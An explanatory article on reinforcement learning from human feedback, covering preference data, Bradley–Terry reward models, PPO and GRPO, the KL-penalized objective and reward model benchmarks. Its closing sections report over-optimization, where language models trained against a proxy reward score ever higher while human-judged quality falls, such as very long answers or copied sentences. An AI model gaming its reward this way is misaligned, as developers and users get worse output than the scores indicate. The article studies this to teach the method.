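# Training AI models from human rankings of their outputs, and why it is called learning from feedback

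## What do people judge, and what is recorded?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers apply it mostly to language models, the systems behind chatbots. People read several answers that the model wrote to the same question and record which they prefer. A second model learns from those records to score any answer, and further training makes the original model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. One variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), omits the separate scoring model, and another, AI feedback, replaces the human judges with a model.

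The prompt is the text someone gives the model, and the response is the text the model writes in return. The people who judge responses are called labelers, annotators, contractors or crowdworkers, depending on the paper. Here, "rater" means any of them.

### What training changes

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in a piece of text and puts out a probability for every possible next piece. The pieces are tokens, meaning words or fragments of words. The vocabulary of GPT-2, the OpenAI model that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from, had 50,257 of them. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is a product:

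p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

If the first token has probability 0.5, the second 0.4 given the first, and the third 0.9 given both, the three-token response has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. To produce text, a program draws one token according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the function again.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that the function multiplies and adds. The version of GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues trained had 774 million weights, and the largest version of its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion. Training only adjusts these weights slightly, making some responses more probable and others less. It doesn't add a list of rules or a record of past judgements to the model.

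In the first and longest stage, pretraining, developers adjust the weights so that the model gives high probability to each token that comes next in a huge body of text. Pretraining alone does not produce an assistant. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, which would be a reasonable continuation of a web page of writing exercises.

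To push the weights towards good answers, a computer needs a number that rises as answers get better. Sometimes a programmer can supply one. A few lines of code can check whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g (an example from Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF), but no one has code that checks whether the poem is good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty with a robot that has to scramble an egg. A formula for scoring the robot would have to work from its sensor readings, and a rough version often leads to behaviour that scores well but isn't what the person wanted.

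Summarization researchers had a rough formula for quality called ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with one a person wrote. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) cites several critics who found that ROUGE tracks human judgement poorly. In the paper's own tests, people rated summaries optimized for ROUGE lower than summaries optimized for a score that a model had learned from human preferences.

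People can usually recognise a better answer even when they could not define one, or write one. RLHF relies on that.

### Demonstrations, labels and comparisons

The best-documented case is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Models have advanced considerably since its release in 2022, but developers have become less open about their data. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with both its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. InstructGPT's data came in three sets: about 13,000 training prompts with demonstrations, 33,000 with rankings, and 31,000 with no human labels.

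A demonstration is a response that a person writes for the model to imitate. Training on demonstrations, or supervised fine-tuning, adjusts the weights so that the model is more likely to produce the person's words. InstructGPT was trained on demonstrations for 12,725 prompts, but that count overstates how much people wrote. Raters often wrote a single instruction with a few worked examples, and the researchers built several training items from it by sampling different examples. Demonstrations for rater-written prompts were also short, with a median length of 18 tokens.

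A demonstration records one complete answer, but not how other answers would compare with it. Stiennon and colleagues point out that training on demonstrations penalizes an invented fact no more heavily than an odd synonym, because both are departures from the demonstrated text. The model also learns to imitate poor demonstrations as well as good ones. Finally, someone has to be able to produce the demonstration. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, using less than an hour of human time. Demonstrating a backflip by steering the robot's joints would have been much harder.

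A single label is a judgement of one response on its own, such as a thumbs up, a "yes" beside "contains violent content", or a mark from 1 to 7. Unlike a comparison, it records whether the rater found the response acceptable. But raters apply different standards. Suppose a generous rater would give two responses 7 and 6, and a strict one would give them 4 and 2. They agree about which is better, but if the generous rater sees only the weaker response and the strict rater sees only the stronger, the data will show 6 for the weaker and 4 for the stronger.

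*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that, across 1,000 responses, one rater's mark on a 1 to 7 scale differed from the rounded average of three others by 1.08 points on average. That is a large difference because about 80 percent of the responses scored above 4, so most of the scale was little used. Even for a single rater, the step from 2 to 3 may not represent the same difference in quality as the step from 6 to 7.

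A comparison records that a rater preferred one response to another for the same prompt, and a ranking puts three or more responses in order. Generous and strict raters who agree on the order produce the same record. Both Christiano and colleagues and Ziegler and colleagues chose this format because people found it hard to give consistent absolute scores, though they reported this more from experience than from measurement. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) cites firmer support from political science, where Carlson and Montgomery found in 2017 that scores inferred from comparisons were more reliable than experts' direct ratings. It also notes that many studies of either format lack a proper test against the other. Developers still commonly train on comparisons, and when they collect absolute scores, they often keep them only as side information.

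A comparison doesn't record how good either response was. Even if both are wrong, the less wrong one is recorded as preferred. The comparison also omits how much better the preferred response was. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine two models tested on three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on the first, an improvement worth 100 units to the user. Model B has neater spelling and style on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. B wins two of the three comparisons, though its improvements add up to only 0.4 units against A's 100.

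They prove that no training procedure that uses only comparisons can pick the most preferred model in every case. This is a worst-case theorem, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. As a remedy, they had five raters state how much they would pay for the better response in more than 25,000 pairs. The raters reported that this took 6 to 10 percent longer than simply choosing. A model trained on these amounts predicted further amounts with 56 percent less squared error than one trained only on comparisons. The amounts were therefore not just noise, but nobody actually paid them, and the test used the same kind of data that one of the two models had trained on.

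An easier fix is to let raters grade the comparison on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Several projects have collected such grades. According to Lambert, the developers then usually reduced them to a plain A or B before training, so the strength of preference was recorded but not used in training.

Marking responses separately and comparing them directly often give different results. Bansal and colleagues collected marks and comparisons of the same 500 pairs, and the two matched in only 40.6 percent of cases. In most of the mismatches, one format had a tie and the other a winner. The two formats gave opposite winners in 14.2 percent of all pairs, or about one in three of the pairs where both gave a winner. Some of this is probably ordinary disagreement between people, which was high in the same study. But the raters' explanations suggest that the task itself changed what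 they attended to. In one case, raters who compared responses liked one for its density, while those who gave marks scored it lower for the same reason.

The way people judged the results also affected which scoring model did better. Bansal and colleagues trained one scoring model on marks and another on comparisons (both from an AI judge, to save money) and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged the picks by comparison, the comparison-trained model improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the mark-trained one by 5.3. When people judged by marks, the gains were about 4 points for the comparison-trained model and about 5 for the mark-trained one.

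### One ranking, written out

InstructGPT's raters gave both kinds of judgement. They rated each response from 1 to 7, answered a list of yes-or-no questions about it, and then ranked all the responses to the same prompt. Only the rankings were used to train the scoring model.

A rater might rank four responses B, A, D, C from best to worst, and mark them 6 for B, 4 each for A and D, and 2 for C.

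| Pair | Preferred in the ranking | Preferred by the marks |
|---|---|---|
| B and A | B | B, by 2 |
| B and D | B | B, by 2 |
| B and C | B | B, by 4 |
| A and D | A | tie |
| A and C | A | A, by 2 |
| D and C | D | D, by 2 |

The ranking yields six preferences but doesn't record how strong each one is. The marks yield five preferences and a tie. They show that the rater placed B further above C than above A, though it is unclear how much a point means. They don't show the rater's slight preference for A over D, which was too small for a one-point difference. InstructGPT's interface also encouraged ties in the ranking, and the researchers dropped tied pairs before training. If the rater had tied A and D there, five pairs would have remained.

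A ranking of K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs. InstructGPT's raters ranked between 4 and 9 responses per prompt, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairs. Across 33,207 prompts, that makes between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before ties were removed.

A million pairs provide less evidence than a million independent judgments would, because one person produced each batch of pairs in one sitting, from one reading of one prompt. If the rater missed a factual error in B and ranked it first when it belonged last, three of the six pairs are wrong. The pairs also constrain one another. Once the rater has put B above A, A above D and D above C, the other three pairs follow. Four responses have only 24 possible orders, whereas six independent choices could come out in 2⁶ = 64 ways.

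When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, a single pass through them made the scoring model overfit, that is, fit the training examples at the expense of accuracy on new ones. Each response appeared in as many as K − 1 pairs, so it could affect that many updates to the model's weights. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together as a single training item. This stopped the overfitting and took less computation, because the model processed each response once instead of once per pair. The 33,000 rankings are therefore a better measure of the human evidence behind InstructGPT than the million pairs.

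### The pipeline and where it came from

OpenAI fine-tuned the pretrained GPT-3 on the raters' demonstrations. The fine-tuned models then wrote most of the responses that raters ranked. The researchers split the rankings into pairs and used them to train a reward model, a second model that outputs a single number, the reward, for any prompt and response. In the last stage, the language model wrote responses to the 31,144 prompts without human labels, the reward model scored each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-reward responses more probable. The researchers subtracted a KL penalty from each reward, which grows as the model's response probabilities move away from those of the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage. No person judged the responses used in this last stage, but the raters' rankings influenced it through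 the reward model. Developers can repeat the cycle by having people rank responses from the newly trained model.

Most of this method predates InstructGPT. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied it to simulated robots and Atari games, with people choosing between video clips one or two seconds long. Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language models two years later. Their raters picked the best of four texts, and 5,000 choices were enough to change a model's style, but 60,000 choices about summaries produced models that mostly copied whole sentences from the article. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues returned to summaries with larger models and closer supervision of the raters, and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to almost anything OpenAI's customers typed in. Raters preferred its largest version's responses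 to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, and they preferred even the smallest version, with 1.3 billion weights, to the GPT-3 with 175 billion.

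## How do comparisons become a score?

Each comparison is between two responses, but the last stage of RLHF requires a separate score for each response, including those no rater has seen. Developers get these scores by training a reward model on the comparisons.

### A language model with one output

As a language model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers at each token, called the hidden state, which encodes the text up to that point. The model's last layer turns this list into one output for every entry in the vocabulary, and those outputs give the probabilities of the next token. To make a reward model, developers remove the last layer and put in one with a single output. They run the prompt and response through the model together, take the hidden state h at the final token, and compute

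r = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

where the w's are the weights of the new layer. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, another chapter of his textbook, describes this as the most common design. The new weights start at arbitrary values, so the first scores are meaningless. Training adjusts them together with the rest of the model, which can already process language and doesn't have to learn that from the raters' choices.

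InstructGPT's reward model started as a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on demonstrations. It had 6 billion weights, even when the language model it scored had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues chose the smaller model because it saved computation and because training a 175-billion-weight reward model could be unstable.

### From scores to probabilities

The training data contains no scores, only choices, so developers need a rule that connects the two. They usually take it from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published a model of paired comparisons in 1952. Each item has a positive strength p, and the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j is

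P(i preferred to j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. A reward model's output can be negative, so developers set p = eʳ, which is always positive. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e to the power rᵢ gives

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as the first score rises further above the second.

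Training looks for the weights that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the single choices. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. Each comparison then contributes

loss = −ln σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

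The derivative of this loss shows how strongly one comparison moves the scores. If the gap is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, the comparison pushes the preferred score up with strength 1 − σ(gap) and the rejected score down with the same strength. The training algorithm then uses these pushes to adjust the weights.

| Gap | Predicted probability of the rater's choice | Loss | Push |
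|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.049 | 0.953 |

A comparison barely changes the reward model if the model already scores the preferred output much higher than the other, but produces a push of almost 1 if the model scores it much lower. The push never reaches zero, so the gap between the two scores would keep growing if every rater made the same choice, but conflicting choices limit it. If 75 percent of judgements favour A over B, the upward and downward pushes cancel when the model predicts a 0.75 probability that a rater will choose A, which corresponds to a gap of ln 3, or about 1.10.

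### What a score means

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give the same probability as scores of 102 and 101, and no number of comparisons could determine which pair a reward model should use. Because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would also leave the loss unchanged. A response that scores 4 on one prompt therefore isn't necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another. Multiplying the scores does matter, since doubling a difference of 1 raises the predicted probability from 0.731 to 0.881. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting all scores so that the raters' demonstrations averaged 0.

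Single labels lead to a different loss. The logistic function now applies to one response's own score, and σ(r) is the predicted probability that a rater would label it good:

loss = −ln σ(r) if the label is good, and −ln(1 − σ(r)) if it is bad

With good/bad labels, a score of 0 means an even chance of a good label, and a score of 1 means a 73 percent chance. Suppose a rater considers two answers wrong but prefers the first. The comparison loss is 0.313 whether the answers score 5 and 4 or −4 and −5. If the rater instead labels both answers "bad", the total loss is 9.02 for the first pair of scores and 0.02 for the second. The labels give the score an absolute meaning, but that meaning shifts if the raters' standard for "good" changes.

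Developers use this second kind of loss mostly where an answer is either correct or incorrect, as in mathematics. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which usually output a probability of correctness at every token of a solution and learn from one label for the final answer. He warns that the literature can be confusing here, because some researchers pair a correct solution with an incorrect one and train on the comparison, which produces relative scores even though the data came from absolute labels.

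### What the model assumes

Suppose raters choose A over B 75 percent of the time, and B over C 75 percent of the time. The scores in each pair then differ by 1.10. These gaps add up, so A scores 2.20 above C, and the model predicts that raters will choose A over C 90 percent of the time. Multiplying the odds gives the same answer without logarithms, since 3 to 1 times 3 to 1 is 9 to 1.

Raters' choices may not fit any set of scores. If they choose A over B and B over C 75 percent of the time, but A over C only 60 percent of the time, no three scores can reproduce all three percentages. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the loss is lowest when A scores about 0.49 above B and B about 0.49 above C. The model then predicts 62, 62 and 73 percent instead of 75, 75 and 60. If the raters instead choose C over A 75 percent of the time, the best fit gives all three responses the same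 score, so the model predicts 50 percent for every pair even though the raters had a clear favourite in each.

Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, attribute such circles to changes in what people attend to. A rater might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity, and C to A because it is shorter. Pooling the rankings of raters who are each consistent but disagree with one another can also produce a circle. One proposed remedy, Nash learning from human feedback, replaces scores for single responses with a search for a language model whose responses people would prefer at least half the time over those of any other model. Lambert considers the Bradley–Terry formula an approximation that often works well, and it remains the default.

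### Training on a whole ranking

For a ranking of K responses, InstructGPT's loss is the average of the comparison losses over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Take the ranking B, A, D, C from the example above, and suppose the reward model currently gives A the highest score. Each response is in three pairs, and each pair pushes it up or down:

| Response, best first | Current score | Pushes from its three pairs | Sum divided by 6 |
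|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | +0.731, +0.500, +0.269 | +0.250 |
| A | 2 | −0.731, +0.269, +0.119 | −0.057 |
| D | 1 | −0.500, −0.269, +0.269 | −0.083 |
| C | 0 | −0.269, −0.119, −0.269 | −0.110 |

The rater put A second, but A's score falls because it was too high relative to B's. Ouyang and colleagues used all the comparisons from a ranking in one training step, which kept the reward model from overfitting and improved its accuracy on new comparisons. Dividing by the number of pairs keeps a ranking of nine responses from counting six times as much as a ranking of four.

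Another option, the Plackett–Luce model, treats the ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks the best of four responses, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. At each step, the probability of picking a response is its strength eʳ divided by the total strength of the responses still available. With the scores in the table, the rater's order has a probability of 0.197 × 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.096, compared with 1 in 24, or 0.042, if all orders were equally likely. With only two responses, Plackett–Luce and Bradley–Terry are the same model.

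### Recovering the strength of a preference

The Bradley–Terry gap between two responses depends on how consistently raters prefer one, not on how much better they think it is. If 95 percent of raters prefer a version with a corrected spelling mistake and 75 percent prefer a version without a dangerous medical error, correcting the spelling produces a gap of 2.94 and removing the medical error produces a gap of 1.10. Raters judge most pairs in a large dataset only once, so the reward model has to estimate consistency from similar pairs.

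Some raters also grade how strong their preference is, from "negligibly better" to "significantly better", and developers have used these grades in several ways. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the gap, such as 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". With a margin of 3, a gap of 1 produces a push of 0.881 instead of 0.269, so strong preferences drive scores further apart. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it brought diminishing improvements. Another method, used with the HelpSteer2 preference dataset, multiplies the loss by 1, 2 or 3 depending on the grade. Other developers trained towards a chosen probability, such as 0.95 for the strongest grade and 0.65 for the weakest.

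Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that people picked these numbers by hand, with no account of how raters arrive at a grade. Their method learns from the data which cut-off points on the gap separate the grades. If the cut-offs for "slightly better" were 1 and 4, a gap of 2.5 would give that grade a probability of 0.64. On new data, the predicted grade was within one level of the rater's about 85 percent of the time, though this measure is lenient because it counts neighbouring grades as correct.

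*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) estimates the strength of preferences from data that raters produce anyway, such as response times. It sorts comparisons from the strongest apparent preference to the weakest, then trains the reward model so that the gaps between its scores for the two responses in each comparison follow the same order. It applies the Plackett–Luce formula to these gaps instead of to responses. An extra item with a fixed gap of zero goes at the bottom of each list, which pushes the score of every preferred response above its rival's. The method uses only the order of the signals and can rank each rater's comparisons separately, so a naturally quick rater doesn't appear to have stronger preferences than a slow one. In simulations with artificial response times, it matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model while using 61 to 83 percent as much data.

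Real judgements gave a more mixed result. The researchers used MultiPref, a dataset from 227 crowdworkers with four judgements of every pair, and tried three measures of how strong each preference was. Using agreement among the four raters improved accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test, by 3.0 percentage points. Response time did poorly, perhaps because the raters also had to answer other questions about each pair. Using the raters' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference improved accuracy by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

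Agreement between raters is also the signal closest to what a Bradley–Terry gap already represents. Its success shows that reward models benefit from knowing how many people share a preference, but agreement is weak evidence of how strongly each person holds that preference. Measuring it also requires several judgements of the same pair, which large datasets usually lack.

*Ordinal* reward models change the model's output. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) keeps the language model's original last layer and has the model rate a response from 1 to 9. The method rescales the probabilities of the nine digit tokens so that they add up to 1. Suppose the preferred response has a 0.2 chance of a 5 and a 0.8 chance of a 7, and the rejected one has a 0.5 chance each of a 4 and a 6. The preferred response then gets the higher rating with probability 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1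 = 0.9, and training raises that probability. The final score is the average rating, which is 6.6 for the preferred response and 5 for the rejected one.

A second version also labels each response good, normal or bad and steers its rating towards 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3 accordingly. When the researchers scored 100 responses that experts had picked as good and 100 picked as poor, the ratings moved into the top and bottom ranges. Even without the labels, good responses generally scored above 5 and poor ones below. Comparisons alone can't set that midpoint, so it probably came from how the language model already used numbers.

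The gains in accuracy were smaller. Switching the same 32-billion-weight model back to the Bradley–Terry loss lowered its accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 percent across the benchmarks. On a test of role-playing responses, the ordinal model scored 64.3 without quality labels and 65.4 with them, while a Bradley–Terry model with a margin scored 64.2. The main benefit seems to be a score that people can interpret, and much of that depends on collecting absolute labels, which comparisons don't provide.

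### How do researchers test a reward model?

Researchers usually measure a reward model by its accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. Raters often disagree, so a reward model can't achieve perfect accuracy on ordinary preferences. Benchmark designers therefore favour pairs with a clearer answer, such as working code paired with buggy code.

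*RewardBench* (2024), the first benchmark of this kind, has about 3,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes scores on it as close to the maximum and notes that it favours reward models trained on preferences generated by GPT-4. Within months of RewardBench's release, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a more serious problem. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse language models when developers used them for training.

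*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with new prompts from people instead of prompts recycled from other tests. Its 1,865 cases cover factuality, mathematics, safety, precise instructions, staying on topic and ties. Outside the ties category, the reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones. Models average about 20 points lower than on the original, but part of the drop comes from this format. A model that wins 90 percent of single pairs would win only about 73 percent (0.9³) of these contests if its errors were independent, and guessing succeeds 25 percent of the time instead of 50. The paper reports that scores correlate highly with how useful a reward model is in practice, based on tests of both picking the best of several finished responses and reinforcement learning.

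Other benchmarks target particular weaknesses. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), RM-Bench tests whether a reward model notices small differences in content when length, formatting and style favor the worse response. JudgeBench has 620 pairs of responses to difficult tasks with objective answers, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* reports that leading reward models and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, score only about 64 percent on it. Newer benchmarks test the kinds of writing people now ask models for. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) covers long texts, and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) covers research reports.

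Accuracy measures only whether a reward model puts responses in the right order. Two models that rank every set of responses identically have the same accuracy, even if one scores a good answer 0.1 higher than a poor one and the other scores it 10 higher. To measure the gaps, Kaufmann and colleagues propose using the correlation between the true and predicted sizes of the differences across many pairs. Computing it exactly requires the true value of each response, which can be known in a simulation but not for real text.

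## How does the score change what the model writes?

After training the reward model, developers freeze its weights and use its scores to train the language model. The language model begins this stage as a copy of the reference model.

### One training step

Suppose the model has only two possible responses to a prompt. It writes A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the reward model scores A at 1 and B at 2. In a training step, the model draws a response, say B, and the reward model scores it. The training program then subtracts a baseline, which is the model's average score on this prompt. Here the baseline is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, so B scores 0.8 above it. Researchers call this difference the advantage. Finally, the program adjusts the weights:

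change in weights = step size × advantage × gradient of ln p(y | x)

The gradient is the direction of change in the weights that raises the probability of response y fastest. If y scores above the baseline, its advantage is positive and the update moves the weights in that direction, making y more probable. A negative advantage moves the weights the opposite way, making y less probable.

The table gives B's probability after one step, starting from 0.2. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model has a single weight, the logarithm of the odds of B against A, and the step size is 0.5.

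| Response the model wrote | Advantage | B's probability with the baseline | B's probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | +0.8 | 0.256 | 0.357 |
| A | −0.2 | 0.203 | 0.184 |

With the baseline, B becomes more probable whichever response the model writes. Without it, the program multiplies by the raw score, and because A's score of 1 is positive, writing A makes A more probable even though B is better. Over many draws, both versions change the weight by the same average amount, but the baseline makes individual steps vary less. The baseline also corrects for the fact that the reward model's training doesn't set a common zero point across prompts. If every response to one prompt scores 100 points too high, the baseline is also 100 points too high, and the advantages stay the same.

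A real model has billions of weights, and all of its responses depend on them. Raising the probability of one response therefore also changes the model's responses to other prompts. More than 96 percent of InstructGPT's data was in English, but when Ouyang and colleagues gave it the French prompt about the frog, it wrote the story in French. (It often answered such prompts in English, though.)

### PPO and its successors

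OpenAI trained InstructGPT with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues at the company published in 2017. "Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model in training. PPO adds two things to the basic step.

The reward model scores a response only once, at the end, though the response may have hundreds of tokens. PPO gets a better baseline by training another model, the value function, to estimate at each token what reward the finished response will earn. If the estimate rises from 1.2 to 1.8 after a token, that token gets a positive advantage. InstructGPT's value function started as a copy of the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues gave their value function separate weights, because updates to shared weights could damage the language model early in training.

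The other addition is a limit on how far each round of training can move the model. Generating responses is slow, so developers make several updates from the same batch. After the first update, though, the batch no longer comes from the current model. PPO compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the batch. Once the current probability has moved too far, commonly 20 percent either way, the token stops contributing to the update. If a token had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage, the batch stops pushing its probability up at about 0.12. The KL penalty separately limits how far the model ends up from the reference model.

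PPO takes a lot of computation because the developers have to run the language model, the reference model, the reward model and the value function together, and the language model has to keep writing new responses. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train a model of 6.7 billion weights this way. Pretraining still takes far more computation. The reinforcement learning stage for the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

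Several newer algorithms drop the value function. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and GRPO uses the group's average score as the baseline. If four responses score 1, 2, 4 and 5, the average is 3 and the differences are −2, −1, +1 and +2. GRPO divides each difference by the standard deviation of the scores, 1.58, and uses the result as the advantage for every token in that response. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used GRPO to train R1, its 2025 reasoning model.

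The September 2026 edition of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers PPO, GRPO and two later variants. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) computes the probability ratio for a whole response instead of for each token. Clipped importance sampling policy optimization (CISPO) caps the influence of a token whose ratio has grown too large but keeps the token in the update. Companies with commercial models seldom disclose which algorithm they use. RLHF is now only one part of the work that follows pretraining. Lambert lists it beside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The training step in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is much the same as in RLHF, but the score comes from checking an answer, for example in mathematics, instead of from raters' preferences.

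### The objective and its solution

All of these algorithms try to make some average reward as large as possible. In RLHF, that average includes the KL penalty:

objective = average of [ r(x, y) − β × ln( p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) ) ]

The average runs over prompts x and the responses y the model writes to them. p_ref is the reference model's probability for the response, and β is a number the developers choose. If the model gives a response twice its reference probability, the penalty is β × ln 2, or about 0.69β. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, averaged over the model's responses, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's.

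Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the model from writing nearly the same thing every time, and it keeps responses similar to those the reward model was trained on.

In the example with A and B, the penalty is zero at first because the model still matches the reference model. Suppose β is 1 and training has raised B's probability to 0.30. B's reward after the penalty is 2 − ln(0.30/0.20) = 1.59. A has become less probable, so its penalty is negative, and its reward is 1 − ln(0.70/0.80) = 1.13. B's reward is still higher, so training keeps raising its probability. When that probability reaches 0.405, both rewards equal 1.295, and the probabilities stop changing.

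The same condition gives the solution for any number of responses. If r − β ln(p / p_ref) is the same for every response to a prompt, then p must equal p_ref times e^(r/β), times a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

p*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of p_ref × e^(r/β) over all possible responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its main title with Lambert's book, gives this formula as the exact optimum of the objective.

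For two responses, A and B, the solution multiplies the reference odds of B against A by e^(1/β), because B scores 1 higher. The reference odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

| β | Odds multiplied by | New odds of B against A | B's probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 1.85 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 5,507 | 0.9998 | 1.61 |

The reward model scores B one point higher than A in all three rows. Whether the language model keeps writing A most of the time or almost never depends on β, which the raters don't set. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β. So a reward model that ranks responses correctly but exaggerates the gaps between their scores can change the language model far more than the raters' choices justify.

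A small β also lets unusual responses become common. Suppose the reference model would write one response once in a million attempts and another nearly every time. To become equally probable, the rare response needs to score 13.8 points higher if β is 1, but only 1.4 points higher if β is 0.1.

Nobody can compute the solution directly for a real model, because Z(x) sums over too many responses. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible responses of 20 tokens. Training approaches the solution by sampling responses and usually stops before reaching it.

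### When the score rises and quality falls

The solution is optimal only for the reward model's scores, which only approximate the raters' preferences. Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could trust the reward model by training summarization models with a range of KL penalties and asking raters to compare the results with summaries written by people. Light training improved the summaries, but with more training the raters liked them less, even though the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually the scores were negatively correlated with the raters' choices, a problem researchers call over-optimization.

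Measuring overoptimization in detail would take a very large number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a model. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-weight reward model as the "gold" standard and defined true quality as its score. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then optimized a language model's responses against each proxy and checked the gold score along the way.

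They optimized in two ways. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the weights alone: the model writes n responses, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gold score:

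best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. For instance, with a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and falls back to zero at d = 5. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

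Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The amount of over-optimization stayed about the same when the language model was enlarged from 1.2 to 6 billion weights.

Surprisingly, models trained with a KL penalty had the same gold score at a given KL divergence as models trained without one. The penalty only made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as stopping sooner would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

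They offer two main explanations for the gap between the scores. The first is noise. If a proxy score is true quality plus a random error, choosing the highest scores also favors errors that raise the score. When quality and error are both normally distributed with equal variance, true quality rises only half as much as the proxy score. But this kind of noise would slow the gold score's rise, not make it fall.

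The second explanation accounts for the fall. Optimization moves the model towards responses unlike those in the comparisons, where the patterns the proxy learned may no longer hold. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues had seen models produce very long answers for this reason in other experiments. The summarization reward model had a similar bias. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the edited version higher 62.6 percent of the time, while people preferred it 76.4 percent of the time.

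The experiment measured only the reward model's errors in copying the gold model. Because the gold model was right by definition, the experiment couldn't show what happens when raters prefer the worse response. The gold model's labels also lacked the inconsistency of human choices.

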